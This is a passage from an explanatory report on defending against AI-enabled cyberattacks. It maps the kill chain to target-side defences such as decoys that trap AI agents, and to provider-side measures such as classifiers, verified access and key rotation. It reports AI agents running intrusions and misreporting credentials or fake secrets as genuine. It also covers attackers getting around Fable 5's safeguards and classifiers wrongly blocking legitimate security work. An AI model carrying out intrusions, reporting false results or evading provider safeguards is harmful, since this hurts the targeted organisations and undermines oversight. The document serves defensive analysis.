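- The pauses between stages have shrunk much more than the stages themselves. Security Arsenal, a security company, suggests watching for many different network-exploration commands in rapid succession, because people rarely run so many without pauses or errors.
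- After a failure, the attacker soon comes back with a changed method that fits the reason for the failure. GTG-20006 is the clearest example.
- One small group is working inside more networks at once than its members could follow.
- Two attackers have nearly the same list of techniques but very different results.
- Incident reports describe decisions, such as an AI picking out a valuable machine, that have no place in the analyst's table.
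- Tests of whole attacks give a much higher success rate than the product of the stages, even when both describe the same attacker and the same network.

None of these signs proves that an AI was in charge. A script can run 20 commands in a second, and a large team can work in many networks. NotPetya spread through companies in 2017 without anybody directing it from machine to machine. But such programs follow rules their authors wrote beforehand. It would be stronger evidence of AI if the attacker's next step depended on something specific to the victim, such as an oddly named folder that turns out to contain the recipes, especially if the same attacker did this in several unrelated networks at once.

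The simplest remedy is to keep the stages and add a few rows about the attack as a whole. These rows should record who or what chooses the next step, how long the attack waits between steps, how many attacks run at the same time, and where a person has to approve or check something. For GTG-1002, the analyst would write that the AI chose most steps and targeted about 30 organisations, and that people approved the break-in, the use of credentials and the theft. The waiting time would stay blank until someone published the logs.

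The row for approvals may be the most important. In Phetmanee's model, a chain's output can't exceed the capacity of the slowest stage that AI can't speed up. In GTG-1002, that stage was probably people checking the AI's claims, which they had to do because it sometimes reported credentials that did not work. An AI that reported its results more accurately would need less checking, so the same people could run more attacks even if it were no better at finding flaws or writing exploits. Testers could measure this by comparing the results an AI reports on a cyber range with what it actually achieved.

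## Choosing where to interrupt inside the target's network

After estimating where AI helps the attacker, the analyst has to decide where to stop the attack. The target controls its own mail, machines, accounts and network. Hutchins and colleagues designed their grid of stages and responses to help defenders find gaps in the defenses of these systems.

### The 2011 matrix

Each cell of the grid holds a defence that does one thing to the intruder at one stage. To deny a step is to make it impossible, to disrupt it is to stop it once it has begun, and to degrade it is to slow it down or make it less effective. For example, an update that removes a software flaw denies exploitation, while a feature that stops the exploit's code from running disrupts it. With the abbreviations spelled out, Hutchins and colleagues filled in the grid like this:

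| Stage | Detect | Deny | Disrupt | Degrade | Deceive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Website visitor records | Firewall rules | – | – | – |
| Weaponisation | Network intrusion detection | Network intrusion prevention | – | – | – |
| Delivery | Alert staff | Web filter | Antivirus on incoming traffic | Holding messages in a queue | – |
| Exploitation | Monitoring software on the machine | Software update | Blocking code from running in data memory | – | – |
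| Installation | Monitoring software on the machine | Confining programs to one part of the system | Antivirus | – | – |
| Command and control | Network intrusion detection | Firewall rules | Network intrusion prevention | Deliberately slow connection | Redirecting the machine to a harmless address |
| Actions on objectives | Activity log | – | – | Limits on data traffic | Decoy system |

"Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense" leaves the sixth column of its table of defensive actions, "destroy", empty without explaining why. A company that damaged an intruder's servers would usually be breaking the law. Of the other 35 cells, 22 have an entry. Every stage has an entry under "detect", but the last stage has none under "deny" or "disrupt".

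To fill in a grid for the bakery, the analyst would take one attack, such as the booby-trapped price list, and enter only the defences that the bakery has tested. The mail filter goes under delivery and "deny", automatic updates under exploitation and "deny", and antivirus software under installation and "disrupt". The last two rows stay empty, so nothing would stop an intruder who got past the first three defences. A second grid, for an intruder who logs in with a stolen password, would have even fewer entries.

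A log that nobody reads should count for less than a working filter. Hutchins and colleagues marked passive detections separately from defences that would block the intruder in their example of three attempts over seven months. For AI-enabled attacks, it also helps to note in each cell what an attacker would have to change to get past the defence and how quickly the defence acts.

MITRE's *Active Defense Strategy for Cyber* (2012) offers a simpler scheme with two stages, each with its own strategy. Before exploitation, defenders try to keep the intruder from getting a foothold. Afterward, they detect the intrusion, respond, and keep the most important systems working.

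### Three attempts in March 2009

Hutchins and colleagues illustrated their approach with three emails that one group sent to Lockheed Martin within three weeks. The first, on 3 March, went to five people who had received similar emails before. It mentioned an aerospace conference and carried a PDF that exploited a flaw in Adobe Acrobat, which Adobe had announced but would not fix for another week. The second arrived the next day. The third, on 23 March, had the subject "Celebrities Without Makeup" and carried a PowerPoint file that exploited a flaw neither Microsoft nor the defenders knew about.

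| Part of the attack | 3 March | 4 March | 23 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipients and bait | Aerospace committee form | New recipients, missile defence conference | New recipients, celebrity pictures |
| Method of hiding the malicious files | Method A, first key | Same method and key | Same method, new key |
| Sender's email address | First address | Same | New |
| Internet address the sender used | First address | New | Same as 4 March |
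| Exploit | Known flaw in Acrobat | Same | Unknown flaw in PowerPoint |
| Back door and its server | First version | Same | Same |

Microsoft fixed the PowerPoint flaw on 12 May, 50 days after the third email. The defenders still blocked that email at delivery. The exploit, the group's most valuable asset, was unknown, but the defenders recognised other parts of the attack that the group had reused.

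The case is good evidence that a new exploit may not be enough for an attack to succeed, but weaker evidence that other defenders could stop such an attack. Lockheed Martin's own response team already knew this kind of email. Hutchins and colleagues also chose the case themselves, and they could not have included an attempt that nobody noticed.

They also pointed out that a team studying only what happened after exploitation would have had fewer indicators, and that the group could have got past its defences by using a different back door and installer.

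### When tools are cheap to rebuild

Hutchins and colleagues wrote at the end of their paper that intruders might repeat themselves out of convenience, personal preference or ignorance, as well as to avoid the cost of replacing tools. Of these reasons, AI weakens cost the most. An intruder who reuses a server out of convenience may keep doing so even when a new one costs almost nothing.

In the 2009 case, AI could have helped the group most with the back door and the method of hiding files, because both are code. A new internet address and a new server take money and some effort, but little skill. The espionage group GTG-20006 used AI for similar work, having its AI agents rebuild its malware whenever security products detected it.

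The security company Arete traces self-modifying malware to the early 1990s, but notes that early examples changed only how their code was disguised or encrypted and added no new functions. *AI-based malware makes attacks stealthier and more adaptive* (Geller, 2025) reports that by November 2025 Google had found at least five malware families that used AI to change themselves and hide.

Defenders can still recognise what the code does. *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026) covers 405 malware samples linked to AI in some way, collected by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. The samples include seven versions of the FunkSec ransomware, all compiled within six days in January 2025. A fingerprint of the first file would have missed the other six. But all seven switched off Windows' built-in protection and deleted backup copies, and the company's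 products raised an alert for every version that ran on a customer's machine.

This result is encouraging, but the records from customers' machines end in June 2025, before attackers had agents that could test and rebuild malware on their own. The samples also exclude any malware that nobody had recognised. A human programmer could also have produced seven versions in six days.

Attackers may also be reusing larger things than before, such as whole hacking frameworks. *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that in December 2026 researchers counted 8,427 exposed control consoles for ARTEX, the AI hacking framework. About nine in ten had first appeared after GitHub removed the software, so the takedown evidently did not stop its spread. But thousands of operators now run the same framework, and defenders who learn how it behaves can use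 that knowledge against all of them. The FBI issued indicators for ARTEX in November. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) describes research on identifying the AI model and scaffolding behind an attack, which would extend indicators to the attacker's AI.

Indicators lose value at different rates. A file fingerprint or a blocked address may be useless within hours, a pattern of behaviour lasts longer, and a trait of a widely shared framework may stay useful until its developers change it.

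### Defences that do not need to recognise the attacker

Some defences work even when nobody has seen the attacker's tools before. In *Machine Speed is a lie* (MalwareTech, 2026), Marcus Hutchins, who stopped the WannaCry ransomware in 2017 and is not the Hutchins of the 2011 paper, argues for putting these first. He points out that fast, automated attacks long predate generative AI. The SQL Slammer worm of 2003 doubled its number of infected machines every 8.5 seconds and reached almost every vulnerable one in under ten minutes. He concludes that the defences that work against even the fastest attacks are familiar and that none requires AI.

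He is right that speed alone is not new. But Slammer could exploit only one flaw, while an AI attacker that finds one flaw fixed can look for another. This favours defences that remove a whole class of opportunities over those that remove a single one.

Phishing-resistant sign-in, such as a passkey or a physical security key, works only with the genuine website, so a fake login page gets nothing the attacker can reuse, however well AI has written it. Microsoft's *Extortion and ransomware drive over half of cyberattacks* (2025) reports that multifactor sign-in, which asks for more than a password, can block over 99 per cent of attacks on accounts. But Help Net Security's *What Microsoft’s 2025 report reveals about the new rules of engagement* reports that more than 97 per cent of those attacks only guess passwords. A defence that stopped all the guessing and two-thirds of everything else would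 reach 99 per cent, so the figure is weak evidence that multifactor sign-in stops skilled attackers. Many organisations also don't apply it to the accounts that programs use, and the GTG-50014 thieves used a stolen developer token in one of their fastest breaches.

For such credentials, it helps more to remove standing access, meaning permissions that an account holds even when nobody needs them. Microsoft reports that attackers consistently exploit unnecessary privileges, and counts strict control of powerful accounts among the best safeguards. A comparison of companies with and without such controls would be stronger evidence. The reasoning is sound, though, because even an AI that searches a network very quickly cannot find powerful credentials that do not exist.

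Separating networks limits how far an intruder can get from the first machine. WannaCry spread through a common file-sharing protocol, so a boundary that blocked the protocol would have stopped it there, however fast it spread. The evidence from attacks using AI is weaker. The attackers at the Mexican water utility never reached its control systems, and most models failed to finish AISI's industrial range, but neither result isolates the effect of separation.

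Backups can deny a ransomware gang its payment, though they do not stop the break-in. Insurance Journal's *Verizon DBIR Says Software Vulnerabilities Aren’t Being Patched Quick Enough* (2026) reports that ransomware featured in 48 per cent of breaches and that nearly 70 per cent of victims did not pay. Some of those victims probably had good backups, while others may have lost their data or refused on principle. FunkSec deleted the copies on the machine itself, so a useful backup has to be somewhere the intruder cannot reach. Backups also do not help if the intruder threatens to publish stolen data.

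### Patching before the exploit arrives

An update is useful against any attacker, but only if it is installed before the attack. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) reports that organisations had fully fixed 26 per cent of known-exploited flaws, down from 38 per cent a year earlier. The median time to fix one fully rose from 32 days to 43. If attackers can now weaponise a flaw within a day, as Microsoft estimates, they have about six weeks to use it before the median fix is complete.

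*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* concerns the organisations most likely to be slow to adopt defences. It cites government figures showing that only 32 per cent of British businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, and 40 per cent used two-factor sign-in. The paper argues that neglecting security was often a tolerable risk because attackers had too few skilled people to bother with every weak company. If AI lets attackers carry out extra attacks with little skilled labour, a company that was never worth attacking may become worth it even if it has not changed.

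In June 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, CISA (2026), responded by ordering federal agencies to rank flaws by four criteria: whether the system is exposed, whether attackers already exploit the flaw, whether they can automate the exploit, and how much control the exploit gives them. According to the law firm Wiley's *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management*, agencies have three days to fix the most urgent flaws and must also check whether anyone has already exploited them on the affected system. The check matters because an update fixes the flaw but doesn't remove an intruder who is already inside. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for the US government, set 7 December 2026 as the deadline for adopting matching rules.

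Even a three-day deadline helps only if a fix exists. In October 2026 the developers of PHP, the programming language behind many of the world's websites, released fixes for two flaws that let outsiders take over a server. Amazon had recorded an attempt to exploit them four days earlier, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026). Operators then spent the day finding out whether they ran PHP, where to get the update and how to check that it had worked.

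*PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) explains that one of the flaws had a history going back to a 2024 audit, but the fix stalled repeatedly while PHP's engineers argued over side effects. An outside review by AI companies revived concern in August. *The AI-Discovered Bug That Could Have Become a Cybersecurity Disaster* (Booth, 2026) reports that exploit attempts surged as details leaked online. Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline, which also breaks the kill chain but makes the sites unavailable.

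### Is one break enough?

Blocking one step stops an attack only if the attacker cannot repeat the step or go around it. Repetition matters most for defences that work some of the time. Suppose the bakery's filter catches nine in ten malicious emails, and the intruder uses AI to write ten that differ enough for each to have an independent chance of getting through. At least one will succeed 65 per cent of the time. If the office computer instead runs only programs the bakery has approved, sending more emails does not help, because they all fail for the same reason.

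A partial defence at a step that all routes share can do more than a perfect defence on one route, because blocking one route leaves the others open. In the earlier example, the intruder could get in by email (0.4) or through a flaw in the website (0.6), for a combined chance of 0.76. Blocking email completely lowers this to 0.6, and fixing the website lowers it to 0.4. If both routes then depend on a connection to the intruder's server, a firewall rule that stops half of those connections lowers the chance of a working attack from 0.76 to 0.38.

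The 2011 claim therefore holds for a stage that every attack route must pass through and that an attacker can't get past by trying again. A defender can meet both conditions against a remote intruder by keeping the recipe on a machine with no network connection. Blocking the address that sent the last malicious email meets neither condition, because the intruder can send from another address or use a different route.

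### Detection in time

A defender has several chances to detect an attack. If each of five stages has an independent 30 per cent chance of raising an alarm, the attacker has a 0.7⁵, or 17 per cent, chance of passing all five undetected. An intruder who logs in with a stolen password and installs nothing may have only three stages to get through, which doubles that chance to 0.7³, or 34 per cent, even though each remaining stage is just as likely to raise an alarm.

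These figures assume that the alarms fail independently. If one product watches all five stages and the attacker has found a way past it, the attacker's chance of going undetected could be as high as 70 per cent. Buying a second alarm of a different kind may then help more than extending the first to another stage.

An alarm also has to lead to a response before the attacker reaches the goal. Suppose an AI needs two hours for each stage, any alarm sounds at the end of its stage, and the bakery's security firm takes five hours to respond. A five-stage attack then lasts ten hours, and only alarms from the first two stages come early enough. The table compares this case with others, again with a 30 per cent chance of an alarm at each stage.

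| Attacker | Response time | Stages at which an alarm comes in time | Chance of stopping the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person, five stages, one a day | 5 hours | 4 | 76% |
| AI, five stages, two hours each | 5 hours | 2 | 51% |
| AI, five stages, two hours each | 20 minutes | 4 | 76% |
| AI, three stages, two hours each | 5 hours | 0 | 0% |
| AI, three stages, two hours each | 20 minutes | 2 | 51% |

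In the second row, the bakery notices 83 per cent of attacks but stops only 51 per cent. Counting only alarms would hide this difference. A faster response cancels the attacker's entire gain from the AI's speed, but not the gain from skipping stages.

Mo Cashman, chief technology officer of the security company Trellix, has proposed that defenders spot an AI-enabled attack within 15 minutes, understand it within two hours, decide what to do within four hours, and act within four to 72 hours, according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI-powered hacking demands response within minutes, cybersecurity experts warn*. This timetable would have been too slow in one of the GTG-50014 breaches, where the thieves had full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Cashman also said that his team had sometimes begun partial repairs within 20 minutes because it had already installed the necessary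 tools at the client.

Defenders save the most time by deciding in advance what a machine may do by itself. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Attacks Surge as Microsoft Process 100 Trillion Signals Daily* reports that Microsoft's AI defences have helped cut response times from hours to seconds, though Microsoft has a commercial interest in this claim because it sells such defences. A fast response to a false alarm can also do damage, for example by shutting down the bakery's ordering website on the busiest day of the year. It is safer to automate steps that are narrow and easy to undo, such as suspending one account for 15 minutes.

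### Decoys for AI attackers

Decoys, which the 2011 matrix lists under "deceive", could in principle trigger such a response reliably, since legitimate users have no reason to touch them. *Optional Traps* (Ghifiardi, 2026) tested this against AI agents that tried to steal records from a mock online service with a real weakness, a page that leaked a working key. In a first trial, an agent ignored every decoy beside that page and obtained the records within six requests.

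Ghifiardi then ran 20 sessions under each of three conditions. With the leak in place, the agent stole the records in all 20 sessions. With the leaking page removed, it never did. With a fake key planted where the real one had been, it also failed every time, and the system cut it off in 19 of the 20 sessions. In these sessions, fixing the weakness was enough to prevent the thefts, and the decoy added a way to detect the agent. The agent ran on a very small AI model. Zero successes in 20 sessions are also compatible with a true success rate of up to about 16 per cent.

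In a separate test, the system refused the attacker's requests within 303 milliseconds of a login to a decoy, while all 100 of a legitimate user's requests went through. In trials with several agents, cutting off one attacking agent broke its chain but left the others running. In another trial, a legitimate AI agent that already had the right key chose a decoy "leaked" key instead and lost its access, so companies that use AI agents can't assume that only intruders will use decoys.

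Roh, Ryu and colleagues (2026), in *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents*, tried a different arrangement for flaws that nobody has fixed yet. Their system plants lures in a web application. Once a visitor takes one, or attacks a spot that the system had predicted, it sends all of that visitor's later requests to an isolated copy. They compared the number of applications that each attacker compromised with and without this defence:

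| Attacker and tasks | Without the defence | With the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, 40 tasks used in the design | 26 | 5 |
| ARTEX, the same 40 tasks | 20 | 0 (31 valid runs) |
| ARTEX, 20 new tasks | 15 | 0 |

In about half of the defended runs, ARTEX's exploit worked, but only on the copy, so the defence broke the chain after exploitation. ARTEX also reported a planted fake secret as genuine on 30 of 120 tasks, so its operator would have received false results. Planning the lures cost a little over $2 per application.

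Roh and colleagues contrast this with AgentTrap, which leaves the real weakness reachable alongside its decoys. AgentTrap reduced attackers' success rate only from 95.8 to 79.2 per cent. That result is consistent with Ghifiardi's first trial, in which the agent didn't need the bait.

Their own system has two gaps. Requests that arrive before it has identified the attacker still reach the real application, and it has to identify an attacker again if they change identity. In the experiments, each attacker used a single connection that the system could always recognise, which a real attacker would not do. Decoys may also work less well on attackers who expect them. *Say Shibboleth* cites a test in which an AI hacking tool correctly identified common decoy systems 97 per cent of the time when its instructions listed the clues, and 19 per cent of the time when they did not.

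### Ranking the interruption points

An analyst can rank the places to interrupt an attack by how many routes each one covers, what the attacker needs to get past it, and whether it depends on someone responding in time. Suppose the bakery's intruder could get in by email, through the ordering website, or with a stolen password for the online recipe store.

| Interruption point | Routes covered | What gets past it | Needs a quick response? |
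|---|---|---|---|
| Block the address of the last bad email | Part of one | A new address | No |
| Update the ordering website | One | Another flaw | No, but the update must come before the exploit |
| Phishing-resistant sign-in for the recipe store | Mainly the stolen password | A stolen login session, or a computer already signed in | No |
| Decoy recipe that raises an alarm | All three, if the intruder opens it | Ignoring it | Yes |
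| Recipe kept on a machine with no network connection | All three | Somebody inside the bakery | No |

The last option is the strongest, but the bakers would have to walk to that machine whenever they needed the recipe. If they soon started photographing the screen, the sign-in would have been the better choice. The ranking should therefore also include the burden on the defender.

Late breaks tend to cover more routes, but the intruder may already have done harm by then, as when Opus 5 failed only at the last step of AISI's hardened range. A sensible plan combines a break where the routes meet with a cheaper, earlier one, so that fewer intruders get that far. Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026) advises companies to prioritize combinations of weaknesses that form a path over isolated ones. A minor flaw on the ordering website may deserve attention before a serious one on a disconnected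 till if the website holds a password for the recipe store.

A defence is probably in the wrong place if it blocks more and more attempts but the number of intrusions stays the same, because attackers are then going around it. Response logs may also show that alarms at the chosen stage usually come too late for anybody to act. It is also a mistake to choose a stage only because attackers often use AI there. Evasion is the most common use of AI in Anthropic's records, but a defender who spends the whole budget on recognising disguised malware does nothing about stolen passwords.

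The most direct way to test a defence is to install it and let testers, using the same AI tools as attackers, try to reach the goal by any route. If they find another route within an hour, the defence delays attackers by about an hour, which is still useful if the response takes 20 minutes.

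## Interrupting the attack at the AI provider

The 2011 matrix has few defences for reconnaissance and weaponisation, because intruders usually do that work where the target cannot see it. But if an intruder asks an AI model to write the back door, the request normally goes to the company that runs the model, perhaps weeks before the price list reaches the bakery's flour buyer. That company can refuse the request, close the account or warn somebody.

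An AI provider can also connect attacks that the targets see as unrelated. In a case like the attacks on about 30 AI companies, a provider whose model does the work can see every attempt and interrupt them all by closing one account. Providers have the most influence over attackers who let the model run the attack, as GTG-1002 did, because those attackers need the model at nearly every stage. But a provider may see a request for a back door and never learn whether anyone sent the back door to a victim.

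### What providers do, and at which stages

| Measure | When it takes effect | Stages it can reach |
|---|---|---|
| Closing accounts | After the provider notices misuse | Any stage the attacker worked on through that account |
| Blocking requests automatically | During the request | Mainly weaponisation, and later stages if the AI carries them out |
| Verifying users | Before risky requests | Stages where attackers and security testers ask for the same help |
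| Limiting release of the strongest models | Before most people can use the model | All stages, but only where the model is better than the alternatives |
| Sharing threat information | After the provider notices misuse | Mainly delivery and command and control, at targets that receive the information |

AI providers often close attackers' accounts too late to protect the first victims, when closure can only prevent later thefts. Anthropic closed the accounts of GTG-10007 after the group had taken students' personal data from an education company and citizens' records from a government agency in Southeast Asia. In another case, a French-speaking hacktivist had already copied about 140,000 records from a political campaign platform, including people's political opinions.

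Information from such cases can still help other targets. Anthropic shared what it learned with authorities and other companies, and it published indicators for several groups. The bakery could use these indicators to block a group's known server until the group replaced it.

The provider can block an attack earlier by running classifiers, smaller AI systems that check what users ask and what the model answers, and stop the exchange if it looks dangerous. Guru and colleagues report that Anthropic's strongest models now block requests for things like ransomware or mass data theft in real time. Anthropic is also developing ways to detect a model that carries out many steps on its own or chooses where to go next in a network. These methods would address the weakness Guru and colleagues identified in ATT&CK, because they cover orchestration as well as individual techniques.

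### Block what is rarely innocent

A filter's side effects depend heavily on what share of the people making a request are attackers. Suppose 10,000 people a week ask a model to look for flaws in code, and ten of them are attackers. A filter that stops nine in ten attackers and one in 20 of the others will block nine attackers and about 500 innocent users. Now suppose 100 people ask for ransomware, and 90 of them are attackers. The same filter will block 81 attackers and probably no more than one or two innocent users.

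Anthropic's rules for Claude Fable 5, a model it released to the public in June 2026, follow roughly this logic. Anthropic sorts requests by how much they help attackers compared with defenders, and by how much harm they could do. Arranged by stage, the rules look like this:

| Stage | Request | Treatment by Fable 5's cyber classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Researching people, scanning public systems | Often allowed, though Anthropic still blocks a large share |
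| Weaponisation | Finding flaws | Often allowed if other models can find them, blocked if they cannot |
| Weaponisation | Writing exploits | Blocked until Anthropic can restrict it to trusted users |
| Weaponisation | Writing malware | Blocked |
| Delivery | Sending malware by deceptive message | Blocked |
| Delivery | Scams that involve no malware | Outside the scope of these classifiers |
| Exploitation | Breaking into systems | Blocked until Anthropic can restrict it to trusted users |
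| Installation | Keeping access | Blocked until Anthropic can restrict it to trusted users |
| Installation | Evading detection | Blocked |
| Command and control | Building hidden channels | Blocked |
| Actions on objectives | Moving through the network | Blocked until Anthropic can restrict it to trusted users |
| Actions on objectives | Removing stolen data, destroying systems | Blocked |

The table shows where an attacker could still get help. The intruder could have Fable 5 research the bakery's staff, and these classifiers would not cover a message that tricks the flour buyer into revealing a password. Anthropic has separate classifiers for some of the excluded topics. This gap matters because many recent intrusions began with a working password or token and needed no malware.

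The cost shares from Google's survey give a rough idea of what the rules can achieve. If AI made both reconnaissance and weaponisation free, the average attack would cost 45 per cent of what it did before. A provider that blocked all help with weaponisation but allowed reconnaissance would raise that to 81 per cent. Blocking reconnaissance too would restore the original cost, but the provider would have to refuse job applicants, journalists and salespeople who look up a company.

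Even a perfect block removes only the help that AI gave. In the terms of the 2011 matrix, the provider denies the step to an attacker who could not write the back door alone, but only degrades the attack of a professional, who goes back to writing it by hand.

Finding flaws is the hardest case, because the bakery's web developer and the intruder may type the same request. Anthropic compares Fable 5 with other widely available models. If those models can also find a flaw, Anthropic prefers to let Fable 5 find it so that somebody can fix it. This fits the definition of uplift, but it means that the flaws Fable 5 is allowed to find change whenever a competitor releases a better model.

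Anthropic also concedes that defenders regularly use some of what it blocks, including methods of evading detection. Security testers need these methods to check whether a client's alarms work.

### Verify users where attackers and defenders ask for the same thing

To serve those testers, the providers check who is asking. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) argues that risk depends on the model, the user and the level of access. The company wants objective criteria for access, such as identity checks, because it does not think it should decide centrally who may defend themselves.

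Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has had three tiers since October 2026:

- Defense Access covers work such as investigating incidents, analysing malware and confirming flaws. Individuals can apply with an identity document, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days.
- Red Team Access covers authorised break-in tests and exploit writing. It is for organisations only, with up to 75 users, and they must provide evidence such as professional certifications or a redacted test report. The target is two weeks, but high demand has made reviews slower.
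- Specialized Access covers tests of critical systems such as power grids. Anthropic reviews each applicant in depth with the US government and allows up to 25 users.

Anthropic forbids some activities in every tier, including mass destruction of data, denial of service, extortion and physical damage. Nearly all of these are final goals of an attack, so Anthropic still allows a verified tester most of the steps that lead to them.

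OpenAI has two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. Blue is for defensive work and reduces refusals on several models, but the newest and strongest ones, such as GPT-6.2 Astra, keep their standard safeguards. Red covers penetration testing and exploit writing, and individuals cannot apply for it. In May, when the programme had a different structure, approved users could analyse malware and look for flaws, but safeguards still blocked credential theft, stealth and attacks on other people's systems, according to OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026).

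A bakery would not qualify for the higher tiers and has nobody to use them. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) offers an alternative in which approved security companies use the models on their customers' behalf, without giving the customers direct access. Small organisations can then benefit without more people having access to the model, though the bakery still has to pay for the service.

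Verification establishes who users are and what they say they will do. It cannot guarantee that an employee of an approved company will stay within the agreed work, so the providers also monitor use. OpenAI acknowledges that it sees less of this use when it has agreed not to keep a customer's data, or when customers reach its models through another company's platform. Anthropic generally requires members of its programme to let it retain data.

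### Wrongly blocked defenders

Neither company has published the share of legitimate security requests that it blocks. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* repeats Anthropic's figure that fewer than 5 per cent of Fable 5 sessions trigger a switch to a weaker model. But that figure combines cybersecurity with biology and chemistry, and most sessions probably involve none of these, so the switches could still affect a large share of security work. Anthropic must have better figures, since how it bills some blocked requests depends on how rarely its classifiers are wrong in that category.

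*Anthropic Cyber Verification Program* (van de Meer, 2026) gives one user's account of a wrong block. In September, Claude Opus 5.5 stopped in the middle of a working session and a weaker model took over. Van de Meer applied for verified access the same day. The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so they can block a session even if the user hasn't asked for anything suspicious.

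*Claudes Cyber-Schutz bremst Security-Arbeit* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes a developer who asked Claude Code to look for simple flaws in his own project. Claude Code found one that took a single line to fix, and then the safeguards stopped the work. He finished the job with GLM 5.3, an open-weight model that anyone can download and run. Anthropic's usage policy explicitly allows people to test their own systems.

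Anthropic accepts such errors deliberately. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of probably harmless requests that the classifiers block so that fewer harmful ones get through. The company made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model so that it could offer the model's other abilities to everyone. By October, Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) stated that the company's generally available models block most cyber work, and directed professionals to the programme. Approved users may still have some requests blocked.

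This trade-off is reasonable for a model that can write exploits better than nearly any human. But security professionals are the people most likely to put up with an application process, and the developer in Cornelißen's example was not one. He had found a flaw and wanted to look for more, which would leave attackers with less to exploit.

### A block matters only if the alternatives are worse

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5 along with Mythos 5, which uses the same underlying model with fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners. On 12 June the US government placed export controls on both models after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June.

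In the meantime, Anthropic gave other models the tasks from the Amazon report. Several weaker ones, including GPT-5.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7, found the same software flaws, and every model it tried could write the one exploit that Fable 5 had produced. Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported method in over 99 per cent of cases but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. This is the clearest published figure on the effect of a safeguard, but it covers only one known method. The classifier barely hindered attackers, because they could get the same help from other models.

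Blocking an attacker's access to a model helps more when that model is far more capable than the alternatives. On AISI's corporate range, an early version of Claude Opus 5 finished eight runs in ten and Kimi K3 finished one in ten. If an attacker lost access to the Claude model and switched to Kimi K3, their chance of success per attempt would fall from roughly 80 to 10 per cent, at least on a network like AISI's with no defenders. But ten independent attempts with Kimi K3 would still give a 65 per cent chance of at least one success.

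Those extra attempts help the provider's measures and the target's defences support each other. A provider that forces an attacker onto a weaker model gives the bakery's security firm more failed attempts to notice, if somebody is watching.

### Open-weight models and the value of a head start

A provider cannot stop an attacker by closing an account if the attacker runs the model on their own computer. The best open-weight models are some months behind the strongest models. Claude Mythos Preview's first complete runs on the corporate range appeared in April 2026, and the single run by the open-weight Kimi K3 followed in July. By that crude measure, the gap was about three months.

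Limiting the strongest models to trusted users therefore gives defenders more time. Shortly before it released Fable 5, Anthropic stated that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had safeguards strong enough for a general release of models as capable as Mythos. Through Project Glasswing, it had given Mythos Preview to organisations that maintain critical software. OpenAI also restricted access to GPT-6 Cyber, which it introduced in November. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*, reports that only a small number of approved customers could use it at first, because of concerns about misuse. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* adds that the company trained the model to stay within the limits that researchers set for a test.

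Defenders have to use the time to find and fix flaws. Three months is about twice the median of 43 days that organisations took to fully fix a known-exploited flaw, but many flaws stay open much longer, and somebody has to find them first. Anthropic (2026) acknowledged in October that its Glasswing partners had found many flaws but had not yet reduced cyber risk enough. It announced free scans for open-source projects and a programme for operators of power grids, water systems and transport networks. A head start may not help the bakery much if the company that maintains its ordering website never installs the fixes.

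### Stolen keys and divided work

Attackers can also use a provider's model with stolen access keys, the credentials that let a customer's software use the model at the customer's expense. According to Anthropic, a thief can sell a stolen key, use the computing power for free, and hide, because the activity appears to come from the key's owner. The French-speaking hacktivist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys. In the ShinyHunters cases, one key lasted an attacker about three weeks. To stop an attack that uses a stolen key, the provider may have to cut off an honest customer.

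Short-lived keys limit how long a thief can use a stolen key. Members of Anthropic's verification programme have to replace their keys at least every seven days, and from 15 December 2026 Defense Access will not allow long-lived keys. OpenAI requires individual members of Daybreak to have a physical security key. A seven-day limit would have shortened the three-week misuse to a week at most, unless the thief could steal a replacement. But these rules apply to verified users, and the thieves took keys from ordinary customers who had left them exposed in apps, websites and public code.

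Verified accounts are even more attractive to attackers because they have fewer restrictions. Anthropic reports that some groups try to reach restricted models through AI vendors, outside testers and trusted-access programmes. One Russian-speaking group tried more than a dozen ways to reach a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released, and all of them failed. The group never broke into Anthropic's own systems, but it stole keys from an AI vendor.

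Misuse is harder to recognise when attackers divide the work between AI providers, as the attackers of the Mexican government bodies did with Claude and OpenAI's models. One provider may see a request to summarise a spreadsheet, which looks like office work, while another sees the break-in in which the spreadsheet was obtained. Sharing threat information between providers helps, but the second provider can act only after the first has noticed something.

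The companies don't claim that their safeguards are complete. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to people who try to get around its safeguards, so it combines refusals, classifiers, access controls and later monitoring. It expects this to make misuse slow and expensive. OpenAI judged in April that its safeguards reduced the risk enough to release its models at the time broadly, but expected later models to need more extensive defences.

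### Did the attack stop or move?

Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos models among the cases it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and it credits their safeguards with greatly reducing the models' ability to do harm. This is thin evidence that the safeguards work, because Fable 5 was available to the public for only about two of those nine months. The attackers were already getting a great deal of help from Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models, so they may have had no reason to switch. Anthropic may also have missed some misuse.

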